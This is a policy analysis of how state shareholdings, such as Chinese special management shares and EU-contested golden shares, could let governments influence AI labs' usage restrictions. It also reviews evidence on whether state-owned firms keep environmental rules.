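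In a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025, Amodei accepted that the company's plan to seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar would enrich dictators (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Anthropic had also turned down Saudi money, The American Bazaar noted.

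Amodei's message is evidence that a company's need for capital can weaken its refusals. He gave up a position he had defended in public because Anthropic needed the money to stay competitive, not because a foreign fund outvoted him, and he told his staff that he wasn't "thrilled" about it. A fund that might invest again next year has the same leverage over a lab that needs more money. If the fund's government wanted a surveillance system for its own police, the lab would have to weigh refusing against the risk of losing the next investment.

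Seven months later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Foreign investment may even have made refusing easier, since a lab with investors in several countries depends less on any one government. This protects a lab only from governments that have not invested in it.

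## What happened when China took 1% stakes in its technology companies?

Chinese state funds own about 1% of certain subsidiaries of ByteDance, Weibo, Alibaba and Tencent. At ByteDance and Weibo, the stake came with a board director and vetoes over content. The US government, by comparison, owns about 10% of Intel and has no board seat. The Chinese stakes are the closest precedent for a government using a tiny shareholding to influence what technology companies allow on their services, but they are hard to learn from because Beijing already had several other ways to control the same companies.

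### A 1% stake with conditions

China calls these stakes "special management shares". Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief based on corporate records, traces the idea to a reform that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2013. A government fund would take a small stake in a large media company or its subsidiary, so that the company could grow with private and foreign money while the state kept its influence. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups buying such shares to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished.

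In 2017 the government made the stakes compulsory for online news providers and began to require platforms to hold a license to distribute news. A source told Reuters (2021) that officials had implied a company could get the license more easily if it accepted a stake. ByteDance's news app Jinri Toutiao and three competitors all received licenses within two years of agreeing to a stake. In an essay introduced by the Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025), the scholar Angela Xiao Wu describes a similar exchange, in which private platforms gave up some decision-making power because they needed the news data streams.

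The buyers are often small companies under the China Internet Investment Fund, which was set up by the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Some have other owners too. For example, a subsidiary of the fund owns 40% of the company that bought into ByteDance, while a Beijing city fund and a company under the state broadcaster own 30% each, according to corporate registry data in the South China Morning Post. Local state broadcasters and media groups also buy stakes.

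The state paid very little for its stakes. It bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit for 2 million yuan, about €275,000, which would value the whole unit at about €27 million. Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that Beijing's city broadcaster paid 1.01 million yuan for 1% of the main unit of Kuaishou, a video app that then had 347 million active users. The state was buying the rights that came with the shares. The shares themselves may have had little financial value, since Chinese internet companies often use contracts to move a unit's profits elsewhere.

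### Why the state buys into a subsidiary

Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows why these stakes are held below the listed company. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so investors in New York and Hong Kong buy shares in a Cayman Islands holding company. That company has no ownership stake in Weimeng, the Chinese firm that holds Weibo's internet content license and domain names, but controls it through contracts. Four employees of Weibo or its parent, Sina, own 99% of Weimeng on paper. They have irrevocably given their voting rights to a Weibo subsidiary, which can also buy their shares.

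A state investment vehicle owns the other 1%. It invested 10.7 million yuan in April 2020 and received the right to appoint one of Weimeng's three directors, along with vetoes over certain content decisions and future financings. It did not sign the contracts that bind the employees, so Weibo cannot vote the state's shares or require their sale.

The state's 1% stake in Weimeng, the company that holds the license, gave it a third of the board. The same stake in the Cayman company would have given it a few votes among many foreign shareholders. For an AI lab that raises new capital every year, the veto over financing could matter as much as the veto over content.

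Reuters found that a golden share often isn't public until its owner registers it, which can take a year or more. One source told Reuters that ByteDance agreed to its stake in late 2019, about a year and a half before the stake was registered.

### The ByteDance director

The state's director at ByteDance's main Chinese unit was Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. The charter gave him a say over strategy, investment plans, mergers, profit distribution, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors could outvote him on some of these matters. His powers over content were stronger, and most have an obvious equivalent at an AI lab.

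| Right in the ByteDance unit's charter | Kind of power | Nearest equivalent at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the appointment or dismissal of the editor in chief | Blocking | Approve who runs usage policy |
| Chair the content safety committee, or choose its chair | Close to directing | Lead the committee that grants exceptions to use restrictions |
| Call a board meeting at any time | Neither, but it forces a discussion | Call the board together as soon as the lab refuses a request |

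The Financial Times described the first of these as a right to appoint the company's chief censor. The clause it quoted requires only that the state director approve the appointment, so ByteDance could presumably still propose candidates. But dismissals also need the director's approval, so ByteDance could not remove an editor whom the state wanted to keep. A government with the same right at an AI lab would not need to review disputed requests itself. It could reject candidates for head of usage policy until the lab proposed someone likely to approve such requests, and then prevent the chief executive from replacing that person.

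Wu seems to have used little of this power in the boardroom. He had an office in one of ByteDance's Beijing buildings but rarely attended meetings, a source told Reuters, and the company usually dealt with the CAC directly. The state also already had someone in the key job of editor in chief when Wu joined the board. According to Sayari, this was Zhang Fuping, who was also secretary of ByteDance's Communist Party committee.

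Accounts differ on why Beijing took the stake. Sayari repeats media reports that Beijing was responding to the Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok's US business and wanted to keep control of the app's algorithm. But if ByteDance agreed to the stake in late 2019, it did so before that attempt began in 2020. ByteDance said the unit had no ownership of, or input into, its global operations. In 2022 executives removed "ByteDance" from the unit's name, hoping to separate Wu from the company's products abroad.

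### Alibaba, Tencent and Kuaishou

Alibaba has sold stakes in at least two units. In September 2022 the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1% of a unit of Youku, Alibaba's video service, and put one of its managers on the board, according to a Reuters report in Sawt Beirut International. A vehicle of the CAC's fund then took 1% of another subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao. Reuters dated that purchase to December 2022 and the Financial Times to January 4, 2023. Guangzhou Lujiao appointed a director named Zhou Mo, which is also the name of a mid-level CAC official. People involved in the deal told the Financial Times that the regulator wanted tighter control of content at Youku and at UCWeb, Alibaba's web browser. The exact rights that came with the stakes are not known.

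In January 2023 Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, was also discussing a stake and pushing for a buyer from its home city, Shenzhen, instead of the Beijing fund that had bought into its competitors. A company may expect easier treatment from a local government that depends on it for jobs and taxes. Tencent does not seem to have succeeded. Sayari found that in October 2023 a company sharing officers with the CAC's other investment vehicles bought into a Tencent subsidiary, Shenzhen Yayue Technology. Sayari lists no rights attached to the stake.

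Kuaishou denied that Beijing's broadcaster could veto its business decisions. It said its Beijing unit was cooperating with the broadcaster on content, Yang and Goh reported for Reuters. Both statements could be true, since a shareholder has no reason to use a veto on a company that already cooperates.

### How much did the share add?

The strongest evidence that the shares changed anything is the formal rights attached to them. Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the stakes in Sina and ByteDance had given the government a director, vetoes over important decisions and "a more direct say over content issues". Angela Xiao Wu, in the Berkman Klein Center's summary, argues that the shares limited what the companies could gain from globalizing markets. Neither measured how a platform's content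 decisions changed after the state took a stake, and researchers do not appear to have published such a study.

It would be difficult to study whether a state stake changes what a company censors. The obvious comparison is between Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, and Kuaishou, whose state shareholder arrived about 18 months after ByteDance registered its own. If Douyin had started to delete far more political material in between and Kuaishou had not, the share would be a plausible cause. But ByteDance had agreed to the stake long before registering it, and may have changed its behavior then. It also had a strong reason to please the regulator while it waited for a license. The license and the share arrived together, so a researcher could not easily tell which had the effect.

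Beijing also had enough power to get most of what it wanted without owning anything. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* explains that Chinese rules give every platform "primary responsibility" for governing the content it carries and treat news more strictly than other material. Regulators could fine a company, cancel its license or block its listing. Xi personally stepped in to cancel the share sale of Ant Group, the finance company started by Alibaba's founder, according to *Beijing’s Tech Sector Crackdown Sends a Clear Warning to Companies Going Global*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

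Defenders of the stakes argue that they prevent worse treatment. Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* gives the example of Didi, a ride-hailing company in which the state held no golden share. The CAC advised Didi to complete a security review before selling shares in New York, but Didi went ahead in June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. The CAC opened an investigation within days, and Didi eventually had to leave the exchange. The article argues that if a state director had been on the board, the two sides would have settled the disagreement inside the company.

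Full Truck Alliance, a trucking platform, is a counterexample because a state shareholding neither stopped its US listing nor protected it afterwards. The CAC's fund had been a shareholder since 2019 or 2020, and a source told Reuters that its holding worked like a golden share. The company also listed in the United States in June 2021, and the CAC investigated it in the same month as Didi.

By early 2023 the government had backed away from large fines, which had frightened foreign investors, but it kept buying stakes. This may have been better for the companies, since a government-appointed director does less damage to a share price than a public investigation. But it didn't make it easier for outsiders to find out what the state had asked for.

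### State money in Chinese AI

The state's first stakes concerned news. By 2021 officials also wanted some control over companies with large stores of data, because they saw that data as a national asset that foreign states might attack or misuse. Both reasons apply to AI developers, whose models produce text for the public and whose servers hold users' conversations.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in a single funding round, with some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions taking part, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Investing does not by itself give them special management shares. An ordinary investor gets a financial return and perhaps some votes, while the stakes in Weibo and ByteDance came with a director and vetoes. DeepSeek's independence would depend more on which of these rights its new investors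 received than on how much they invested.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested how models answer questions about Taiwan, attributes Chinese models' avoidance of sensitive subjects to Chinese law. Developers impose these limits through training and by filtering what passes through their online services. The models refuse to answer or give evasive answers on topics such as Tibet and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The paper cites 2025 research on this behavior in DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. A Chinese developer with no state investor would have to obey the same rules, so state shareholders did not cause this behavior.

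### Which lessons apply to a democracy

American labs have protections that Chinese platforms lack. A federal judge suspended the broadest penalties against Anthropic within a month. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a platform could not expect a judge to suspend an order from the CAC. American reporters and a shareholder's lawsuit also exposed the pressure on U.S. Steel and Intel, while a foreign newspaper revealed the details of ByteDance's charter. American companies also have no internal party committee with its own secretary.

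China wants platforms to refuse more of what their users post, while the Pentagon wants AI labs to refuse less. A veto over content suits China's goal because it stops publication. It would help the Pentagon less, because it cannot lift a ban that a lab already has. The power to approve who runs a lab's usage policy would be more useful to the Pentagon, since that person can loosen restrictions as well as tighten them.

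The leverage a government gains from licensing a company also exists in the United States. Chinese platforms accepted state shareholders when they needed permission to carry news, much as U.S. Steel accepted a golden share when its sale needed presidential approval. In 2026 the US government delayed an OpenAI model and put export controls on Anthropic's, so labs already depend on the government for permission to sell. A company in that position is not acting fully voluntarily when it offers the government shares.

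A government could also leave a lab's parent company alone and take 1% of the subsidiary that holds its security clearances and signs its defense contracts, along with one board seat and a veto over changes to contract terms. The parent's charter, mission and public board would look the same, so anyone assessing the lab's independence would have to check who owns the subsidiary and what rights come with each share.

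Such a share would matter more at an American lab than Wu's empty chair suggests. In China the share may have added little because the regulator could already order a platform to remove almost anything. American officials have no such general power over a lab, so a director and a few vetoes would give them much more power than they have now. Courts could limit how officials used those rights, but only in disputes that reached a judge, and disputes settled in the boardroom would not.

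## What have EU courts ruled about golden shares and state board seats?

Between 2000 and 2013 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on golden shares 18 times and upheld only two arrangements, according to ECGI. To protect investors, the judges asked whether a state's veto or board seat would discourage people in other countries from buying shares, not whether the company should be able to refuse the state. A European lab could still benefit, because a government must stop using a right that the Court finds unlawful.

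### How the Court decides

The EU treaties ban restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and between them and the rest of the world. Buying shares is a movement of capital whether the buyer wants to help run the company or only earn a return, according to the European Commission's *Case Law Guide of the European Court of Justice*. So a state's special right in a company may breach this ban if it could deter buyers.

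That is easy to show, because the right does not have to treat foreigners worse than locals, and the Commission, which usually brings these cases, does not have to find an investor who stayed away. Portugal argued that its special rights in the energy company GALP could not be deterring investors because GALP already had several foreign shareholders. The judges replied that a potential deterrent was enough, as Szabados recounts in *Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice*.

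The government can then try to justify the right by showing that it serves a public interest, such as public security, and applies to everyone alike. The right must also be proportionate, meaning it suits its aim and goes no further than the aim requires. Governments cannot decide for themselves what counts as public security. The Court accepts that justification only when a real and serious danger threatens one of society's basic interests.

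The Court of Justice rejected a softer test proposed in 2001 by Dámaso Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer, one of the advocates general who advise the judges. He argued that states may organize company ownership as they see fit, particularly in strategic sectors such as energy, so long as they do not discriminate against citizens of other member states (summarized in the Court's *According to Advocate General Damaso Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer, National Regulations*, 2001). He relied on a treaty article that leaves each country its own system of property ownership, but the judges held that this article does not exempt a state from the basic freedoms. Under his test, a government could have kept almost any veto that applied equally to domestic and foreign buyers.

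### Belgium kept its share and France lost its own

On June 4, 2002, the Court ruled on golden shares in Belgian and French energy companies. Each government wanted to secure supplies in a crisis and had placed two non-voting representatives on the company's board.

Belgium held shares in SNTC, which owned the country's main energy pipelines, and in the gas company Distrigaz. Under the decrees described in the Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002), each company had to notify the energy minister before selling its strategic assets, pledging them as security or changing their use. The minister had 21 days to object. The government's representatives on the board could also ask the minister, within four working days, to annul a board decision that conflicted with national energy policy. The request suspended the decision, which became final if the minister did not annul it within eight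 working days.

The judges accepted this for several reasons. The company didn't need prior approval for its decisions, so they stood unless the minister acted. The vetoes covered only the strategic assets and management decisions about them. The minister could step in only when energy policy goals were under threat, had to give written reasons, and could be challenged in court.

The Commission had argued that Belgium could protect its gas supply less intrusively, through long-term planning, licenses or precise standards for the companies. The judges were not convinced that planning or licensing alone would allow a fast enough reaction in a crisis. They thought detailed standards might restrict the companies even more than a right to object in specific situations.

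The court was generous to Belgium in two respects. The government wrote the energy policy guidelines that a board decision could breach, so it partly controlled the limit on the minister's power. The judges also relied on Belgium's account, which the Commission did not dispute, that the minister had to give reasons and that the minister's decisions could be challenged in court. Belgium had never used either share, so nobody knew how a minister would behave under pressure.

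France held a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Under a 1993 decree, investors needed the economy minister's approval to hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company. The minister could also block the sale of majority stakes in four subsidiaries, including the ones in Gabon and Congo. France said that in a serious crisis it would have to requisition Elf's crude oil reserves abroad, and that it could do so only if the company's headquarters stayed in France.

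In *Commission v France* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted France's aim of protecting its petroleum supplies but rejected its method. The decree said only that the golden share protected the national interest, so investors could not know when the minister would approve a purchase. The judges thought that so much discretion could shut out foreign capital altogether. Before the case began, France had drafted an amendment requiring approval only where a purchase might disrupt petroleum supplies, but the Commission considered that inadequate too.

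A right to object can be unlawful, just as a right to approve can, even though decisions go through when the government has no complaint. France's power over the four subsidiaries was a right to object, and the judges struck it down because nothing limited the minister's discretion.

The golden share in U.S. Steel would be hard to defend by the standard of the Belgian share, because the president can block a listed decision just by not replying. Israel's procedure for large purchases of ZIM shares is much closer to what the Court approved, because it includes a deadline, stated reasons and court review.

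### Portugal, Britain and Italy

The Court also ruled against Portugal in June 2002. Under a 1990 law, Portugal had capped foreign shareholdings in privatized companies. The case covered firms in banking, insurance, energy and transport, according to a Court of Justice press release. The caps openly treated foreign buyers differently from Portuguese ones, which even the advocate general's softer test would not have allowed.

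In 2003 the Court ruled against Britain's golden share in the British Airports Authority because it deterred investors without adequate justification. In 2009 it ruled against Italy, whose government could object when anyone acquired 5% of the votes in certain strategic companies. The government could also veto a merger, a move of the headquarters abroad, a change in the company's purpose, or a change to the articles of association (the company's founding rules) that would remove these powers. The Commission argued that Italy had not said clearly enough when the government could use its powers. Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer, who advised the Court in this case too, pointed out that Italy could have kept enough ordinary shares to block major decisions.

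Portugal lost three more cases in 2010 and 2011, over Portugal Telecom and the energy companies EDP and GALP. At Portugal Telecom, the state's rights included vetoes over the appointment of some directors. Portugal argued that such rights were a private matter between shareholders because they came from the companies' own articles. The judges rejected this argument because the state had used its majority to put the rights in the articles before it sold its shares, and a private investor could not have kept the same privileges under ordinary company law.

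This reasoning matters for a lab that has never belonged to the state. A government would have no majority and would have to negotiate for its rights, as the US government did with Intel. Szabados describes a disagreement about such cases. Miguel Poiares Maduro, another advocate general, argued that the treaties bind a state even when it acts as an ordinary market participant. Other lawyers think the Court objects only when a state gets more power than its shareholding would normally give it. In the EDP case, the judges remarked that legislation could lawfully give any shareholder with a large enough minority stake the right to appoint a director, provided the state was not the only one eligible.

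It is also unsettled whether investors from outside the EU can challenge a state veto. The Court sometimes treats a veto as a limit on the free movement of capital, which protects investors from anywhere, and sometimes as a limit on freedom of establishment, the right of EU investors to set up and run businesses in another member state. It relied mainly on free movement of capital in the Portuguese cases, but in the Italian case and a 2012 case against Greece it applied freedom of establishment to vetoes over major company decisions. An American or Gulf fund that owned part of a French lab might therefore be unable to challenge a French veto, although Szabados notes that it could get round this by investing through a company set up inside the EU.

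### Volkswagen and the state's board seats

The best-known case concerned voting seats on a company's board, and it shows why a government cannot easily justify a special position in a company by citing a good cause.

In the 1950s, workers and trade unions, the German federal government and the state of Lower Saxony all claimed ownership of Volkswagen. They settled in 1959. According to Germany's account in the Court of Justice's *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2007), the workers and unions gave up their claims in return for protection against a single dominant shareholder. A law of 1960 put the settlement into effect. The Commission attacked three of its rules:

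- No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned.
- Major decisions needed more than 80% of the votes at a shareholder meeting, where ordinary German law required 75%.
- The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers, for as long as they owned any shares at all.

Together, the first two rules strengthened Lower Saxony's position. In the company with 1,000 votes, blocking a major decision would take 251 votes under ordinary law but only 200 under the Volkswagen law, exactly what Lower Saxony had with its 20% stake. A buyer with 600 shares would normally outvote it, but the cap limited that buyer to 200 votes too.

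Germany argued that the law only recorded a private agreement. The judges ruled that turning an agreement into legislation makes it a state measure, because the parties can no longer change it without parliament. A government that passed a law to protect a lab's safety trust from a hostile buyer could face the same objection, even if the lab had asked for the law.

The judges found that all three rules gave the public shareholders more influence than their investment justified. Ordinary company law would have let the two governments together appoint at most three supervisory board members, not four. Germany said the arrangement protected workers, jobs and small shareholders, but according to the Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007), Germany could not explain why any of these aims required the state to hold such a strong and irremovable position.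 A government that wanted a board seat at an AI lab for safety reasons would have to explain how its director would make the lab safer, and why a law could not do the same.

The seats without votes have faced fewer legal problems. The Court upheld Belgium's, even though the representatives could ask a minister to annul decisions, and the Commission never challenged France's. An observer seat limited to listed subjects seems fairly safe in EU law, although it would still let a ministry see the lab's plans.

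Germany repealed the voting cap and the law's appointment right but kept the 80% rule. The Commission sued again and asked the Court to fine Germany about €283,000 a day until it complied, plus a lump sum that would have reached about €68 million by the day of the judgment. The judges dismissed the case. The Court of Justice's *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (2013) explains that the 2007 ruling had condemned the 80% rule only in combination with the cap, so Germany had complied once it repealed the cap. Some accounts get the outcome wrong, including ECGI's briefing, which reports that the Court found Lower Saxony's blocking minority disproportionate.

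The judges did not decide whether the 80% rule would be lawful on its own. They also declined to examine Volkswagen's articles of association, because the 2007 ruling had dealt only with the Volkswagen Law. Szabados points out that the articles still contained the right to appoint directors and the lower threshold for blocking decisions. Lower Saxony therefore kept a right very similar to the one it had lost in legislation.

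This may also explain the count of two surviving arrangements. Szabados treats Belgium as the only state to have successfully defended its special rights. The second is probably the Volkswagen blocking minority, which the Court left in place without testing whether it was proportionate.

### What governments did after they lost

Most governments formally gave up their golden shares. A 2017 study by Benjamin Werner, summarized by ECGI, found that they did so more readily when they already had another way to protect the same interest. France could give up its share in Elf because it could screen foreign investments in energy. Britain had regulators for water and electricity. Germany and Italy had no comparable fallback and resisted for years. Portugal and Greece gave up their shares as a condition of their financial rescues.

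Werner's finding suggests that a ruling against a golden share may not reduce a government's influence much. Governments gave up their golden shares most willingly in the companies where they needed them least. A European ministry with powers like those the US government used against Anthropic could lose its golden share in a lab and still have many ways to punish the lab for refusing a request.

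Buyers rushed to take over British electricity companies once their voting caps expired, which is some evidence for the Court's view that special rights deter investors. But the European Commission paid for Oxera's study of those takeovers while it was bringing these cases, and the findings apply more to voting caps than to a narrow veto such as Belgium's.

Governments have since turned to investment screening, which means reviewing foreign purchases for risks to security or public order. An EU regulation, fully in force since October 2020, lets governments and the Commission share information about such purchases. By the end of 2024, 24 of the 27 member states had screening laws, and they notified 477 investments to the EU system that year. In December 2025 the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission reached a provisional agreement on a stricter version. It would:

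- require every member state to screen investments
- set a minimum range of investments that all of them must cover
- include purchases by EU subsidiaries of foreign companies

Each government would still make its own decision.

Screening affects who may buy into a lab and does not directly concern how customers use its models. But a government can ask for other things when it approves a purchase, as in the U.S. Steel and ZIM deals, and a European government could raise military work in the same way. Investors could question whether a written condition had anything to do with security, but they would have little to challenge if an official only mentioned the demand by phone.

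The Court has been more lenient toward governments that keep companies entirely public. In 2013 it held that a Dutch law barring private investors from buying electricity and gas networks restricted the movement of capital, but that the reasons for public ownership could help justify the restriction. Szabados concludes that a state has considerable freedom before it privatizes a company and very little afterward. A government that fears a court will strike down its veto therefore has some reason to own more of the company instead. Ordinary majority ownership would give it far more power over a lab's refusals than a golden share.

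### Two golden shares in an imaginary lab

Suppose an EU member state obtained one of two special rights in a private lab. The first would let a minister veto any change that weakened the lab's published safety rules, and the second would let the minister order the lab to supply its models to the armed forces. No EU court has ruled on anything like either right, so the results below are estimates based on the energy cases.

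| Question | Veto over weaker safety rules | Power to order military supply |
|---|---|---|
| Could it deter investors? | Yes | Yes, probably more |
| Is there a public interest? | Yes, if the danger is specific | Yes, in a real emergency |
| Does it suit the aim? | Only partly | Yes |
| Does it go too far? | Depends on the drafting | Almost certainly, as written |

#### The safety veto

The veto would clearly restrict investors, because someone who wanted the lab to release models faster could not buy enough shares to change the rules. The government would have to defend the veto as a matter of public security. That would take something more definite than a general worry about AI, such as evidence that the lab's models could help people make biological weapons and that a particular rule reduced that danger.

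The golden share could follow Belgium's model. The lab would notify the minister before changing a listed rule, the minister would have 21 days to object and give reasons, and the lab could go to court. The word "weaken" would need a definition, since a lab that replaced an outdated test with a better one might appear to be dropping a safeguard. Without clear criteria, the minister would have as much discretion as France's minister had over Elf.

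The harder problem is whether the veto would work. It would stop a lab from changing the text of a rule, but not from hiring lenient testers. It also would not bind the lab's competitors. Belgium's pipelines had no substitute, so controlling the two companies did much to secure the gas supply, but several companies can release a dangerous model. A court could reasonably ask why the government had not passed a safety law for all of them, which would also avoid burdening only this lab's investors.

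The government could cite the Belgian judgment in response. The judges in that case thought that a right to object in specific situations might interfere less than detailed standards, and they expected the Commission to show that a less restrictive alternative would work. That reasoning might be enough to justify a safety veto, especially in a field where rules go out of date quickly. On balance, a carefully drafted veto has a reasonable chance of being upheld, but it would be less secure than Belgium's.

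The Belgian precedent may also not apply to frontier labs at all. In 2002 the judges accepted that a state may have good reasons to keep some influence over companies that were "initially public and subsequently privatised", but frontier labs have always been private. A government could argue that public security matters just as much whoever founded the company. That seems right, but the government would be claiming a new power rather than keeping influence it already had.

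#### The power to order supply

The second right would fail most of the tests that Belgium passed. Belgium's minister had to let the company make its own decisions and could only object to them. This minister would make the decision for the lab, at any time, without having to name a threat or meet a deadline. The government could often get what it needed less intrusively, for example through a contract with a long notice period or a purchase from another lab.

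But a government could keep much of this power by narrowing it. It could limit itself to objecting only when the lab tried to withdraw a model that the army was already using, only during an armed emergency, and only within 21 days, with reasons and a right for the lab to go to court. The judges have accepted that a country may secure a minimum supply of energy in a crisis, and a government could argue that its army needs a model in the same way. The narrower power might well survive in court, and it would still prevent the lab from withdrawing the model when its refusal would matter most.

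So the Court's test limits when and how a government may use a special right, but it depends little on what the government wants the company to do. If the aim is legitimate, a narrow power to keep a lab serving a military customer can be as lawful as a narrow power to keep its safety rules in place. The test also doesn't distinguish between uses the lab considers harmful and uses it considers merely unprofitable.

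Another weakness is that these cases take years. The Commission first wrote to Belgium and France in 1998, and the judgments came four years later. The Volkswagen law had been in force for 47 years when the Court ruled against it. Anthropic had three days to answer the Pentagon's ultimatum. An investor could seek a faster order from a national court, but shareholders who hoped for military revenue would have no reason to help a lab refuse it.

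### The exception for defense

Article 346 of the treaty contains a separate exception that could matter more for the second share than for the first. It lets a member state take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in connection with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. Belgium and France did not rely on it in 2002, since their cases concerned gas and oil. The exception may help explain why France has been able to keep a golden share in the defense company Thales.

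A government that wanted to order a lab to supply its army would probably invoke this article. The main difficulty would be that a general-purpose model, which writes software for banks and also plans operations for an army, does not easily fit the exception. The exception covers a list of military goods that the member states drew up in 1958, and measures taken under it must not harm competition in products that are not specifically military. If the state ordered the lab to reserve computing capacity for the army, ordinary customers might wait longer or pay more, and the article rules out that kind of side effect.

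The government's argument would be stronger for a version of the model that the lab had trained only for defense customers, such as Claude Gov in the United States. It would be stronger still if a separate subsidiary owned that version and the state took its golden share in the subsidiary, as Chinese state funds have done with internet companies. Investors in the parent would then have less to complain about, because the state's veto would not affect most of what they owned.

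Article 346 also lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Belgium's share survived partly because the minister had to give reasons that a court could check. In a dispute over a classified military use, a ministry could try to withhold the facts behind its reasons, and the lab might have to argue that an order was disproportionate without being able to show judges what the ministry was doing with the lab's model.

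## Do state-owned companies keep safety rules better than private ones?

A court reviewing a safety veto under EU law would ask whether the state's special rights make a lab safer. We can't measure this directly because there are too few frontier labs and too little state ownership among them. The closest evidence concerns pollution and drinking water, where operators, like AI labs, must spend money now to prevent harm to other people. In the United States, government-owned facilities broke environmental rules more often than private ones. But in a study of 44 countries, listed companies with a large state shareholder had better environmental ratings than other companies.

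### Air and water rules in the United States

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same law. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. They also examined 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments, mostly local ones, owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The regressions controlled for factors including the facility's past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states.

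| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
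| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The absolute gaps are small. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year, so a 9% relative difference is roughly one percentage point.

Monitoring violations are the closest match to a lab breaking its safety commitments. A utility commits one when it fails to take enough water samples, analyze them properly or report the results on time, much as a lab might skip a promised test or publish the result late. Health violations are a weaker guide to how well a utility is managed because they also depend on how clean its source water was.

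When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to the variety of facilities. The records leave out violations that regulators never reported. Regulators probably overlook violations by public bodies more often, which would make the true gap larger.

An earlier paper by Davies and Probst, *Regulating Government*, also found that public bodies were more likely to violate the Clean Water Act. It described the Department of Energy's nuclear sites as the country's worst hazardous waste problem. Many of those sites made material for nuclear weapons, so government ownership did not prevent serious harm even where the government was also the military customer.

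### Why a public owner might break more rules

Konisky and Teodoro assume that a manager obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the expected cost of breaking it. Suppose a plant can comply for $1 million, and the fine for breaking the rule is $10 million. If a private plant has a 12% chance of paying the fine, its expected loss is $1.2 million, so it complies. If a public plant is 20% less likely to pay, its chance is 9.6% and its expected loss is $960,000, so it saves money on average by breaking the rule.

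Public managers also find it harder to pay for compliance, because they need political support to raise prices, while a private firm can often pass the cost on to its customers. And allies in government can help public managers avoid the consequences of breaking rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of environmental rulings over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress.

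Regulators have their own reasons to go easy on public bodies. They cannot threaten to put the U.S. Navy out of business, and when they fine a public utility, the people it serves pay the fine. They may also see the utility's managers as fellow public servants.

Most of this would not apply to a lab in which the state owned 5%. The lab would still have private shareholders and competitors, and it could still go bankrupt. A $100 million fine would cost the public's stake only about $5 million. Under the Sanders bill, the same fine would cost the public's stake $50 million, and the regulator would be punishing a company whose directors a federal commission had helped choose. A lab under the bill would be closer to the public utilities in the study, though it would still have competitors.

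In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky called selling government facilities one of several possible remedies, along with stronger incentives for public agencies and more help to comply.

### State shareholders and environmental ratings

The evidence in favor of state ownership comes from companies that more closely resemble an AI lab with a government shareholder. *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021) studied 3,902 listed firms from 2004 to 2017. It classified a firm as state-owned if a government controlled at least 25% of the votes, and about 8% of the sample met that threshold. Its main measure was a Thomson Reuters rating from 0 to 100 that compares each firm with others in its industry.

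State-owned firms scored 7.6 points higher than other firms in the same country and industry. After the researchers controlled for size, profitability, institutional investors and other factors, the gap fell to 3.3 points. On the part of the rating that covers emissions reduction, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, in the roughly half of the sample with carbon dioxide data, state-owned firms emitted less relative to their assets.

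To test whether ownership caused the difference, Hsu and colleagues compared state-owned firms with other firms after outside events. State-owned firms improved by about 3.3 points more than others after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, and utilities in countries with many reactors accounted for much of the response. In the year after a country's government moved to the left, state-owned firms improved by about four points more than others. That result is statistically weak, and they found no matching change when a government moved to the right.

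They offer two explanations. Governments may use these companies to deal with harms that the market doesn't correct, and managers can cooperate because they face less pressure for quick profit. Or managers may spend the company's money on good causes to build their own reputations. The effect was stronger in countries with weak environmental regulation, which fits the first explanation. It was also stronger when the chief executive was at least 60 or had been in the job for a long time, and weaker in well-governed firms, which fits the second.

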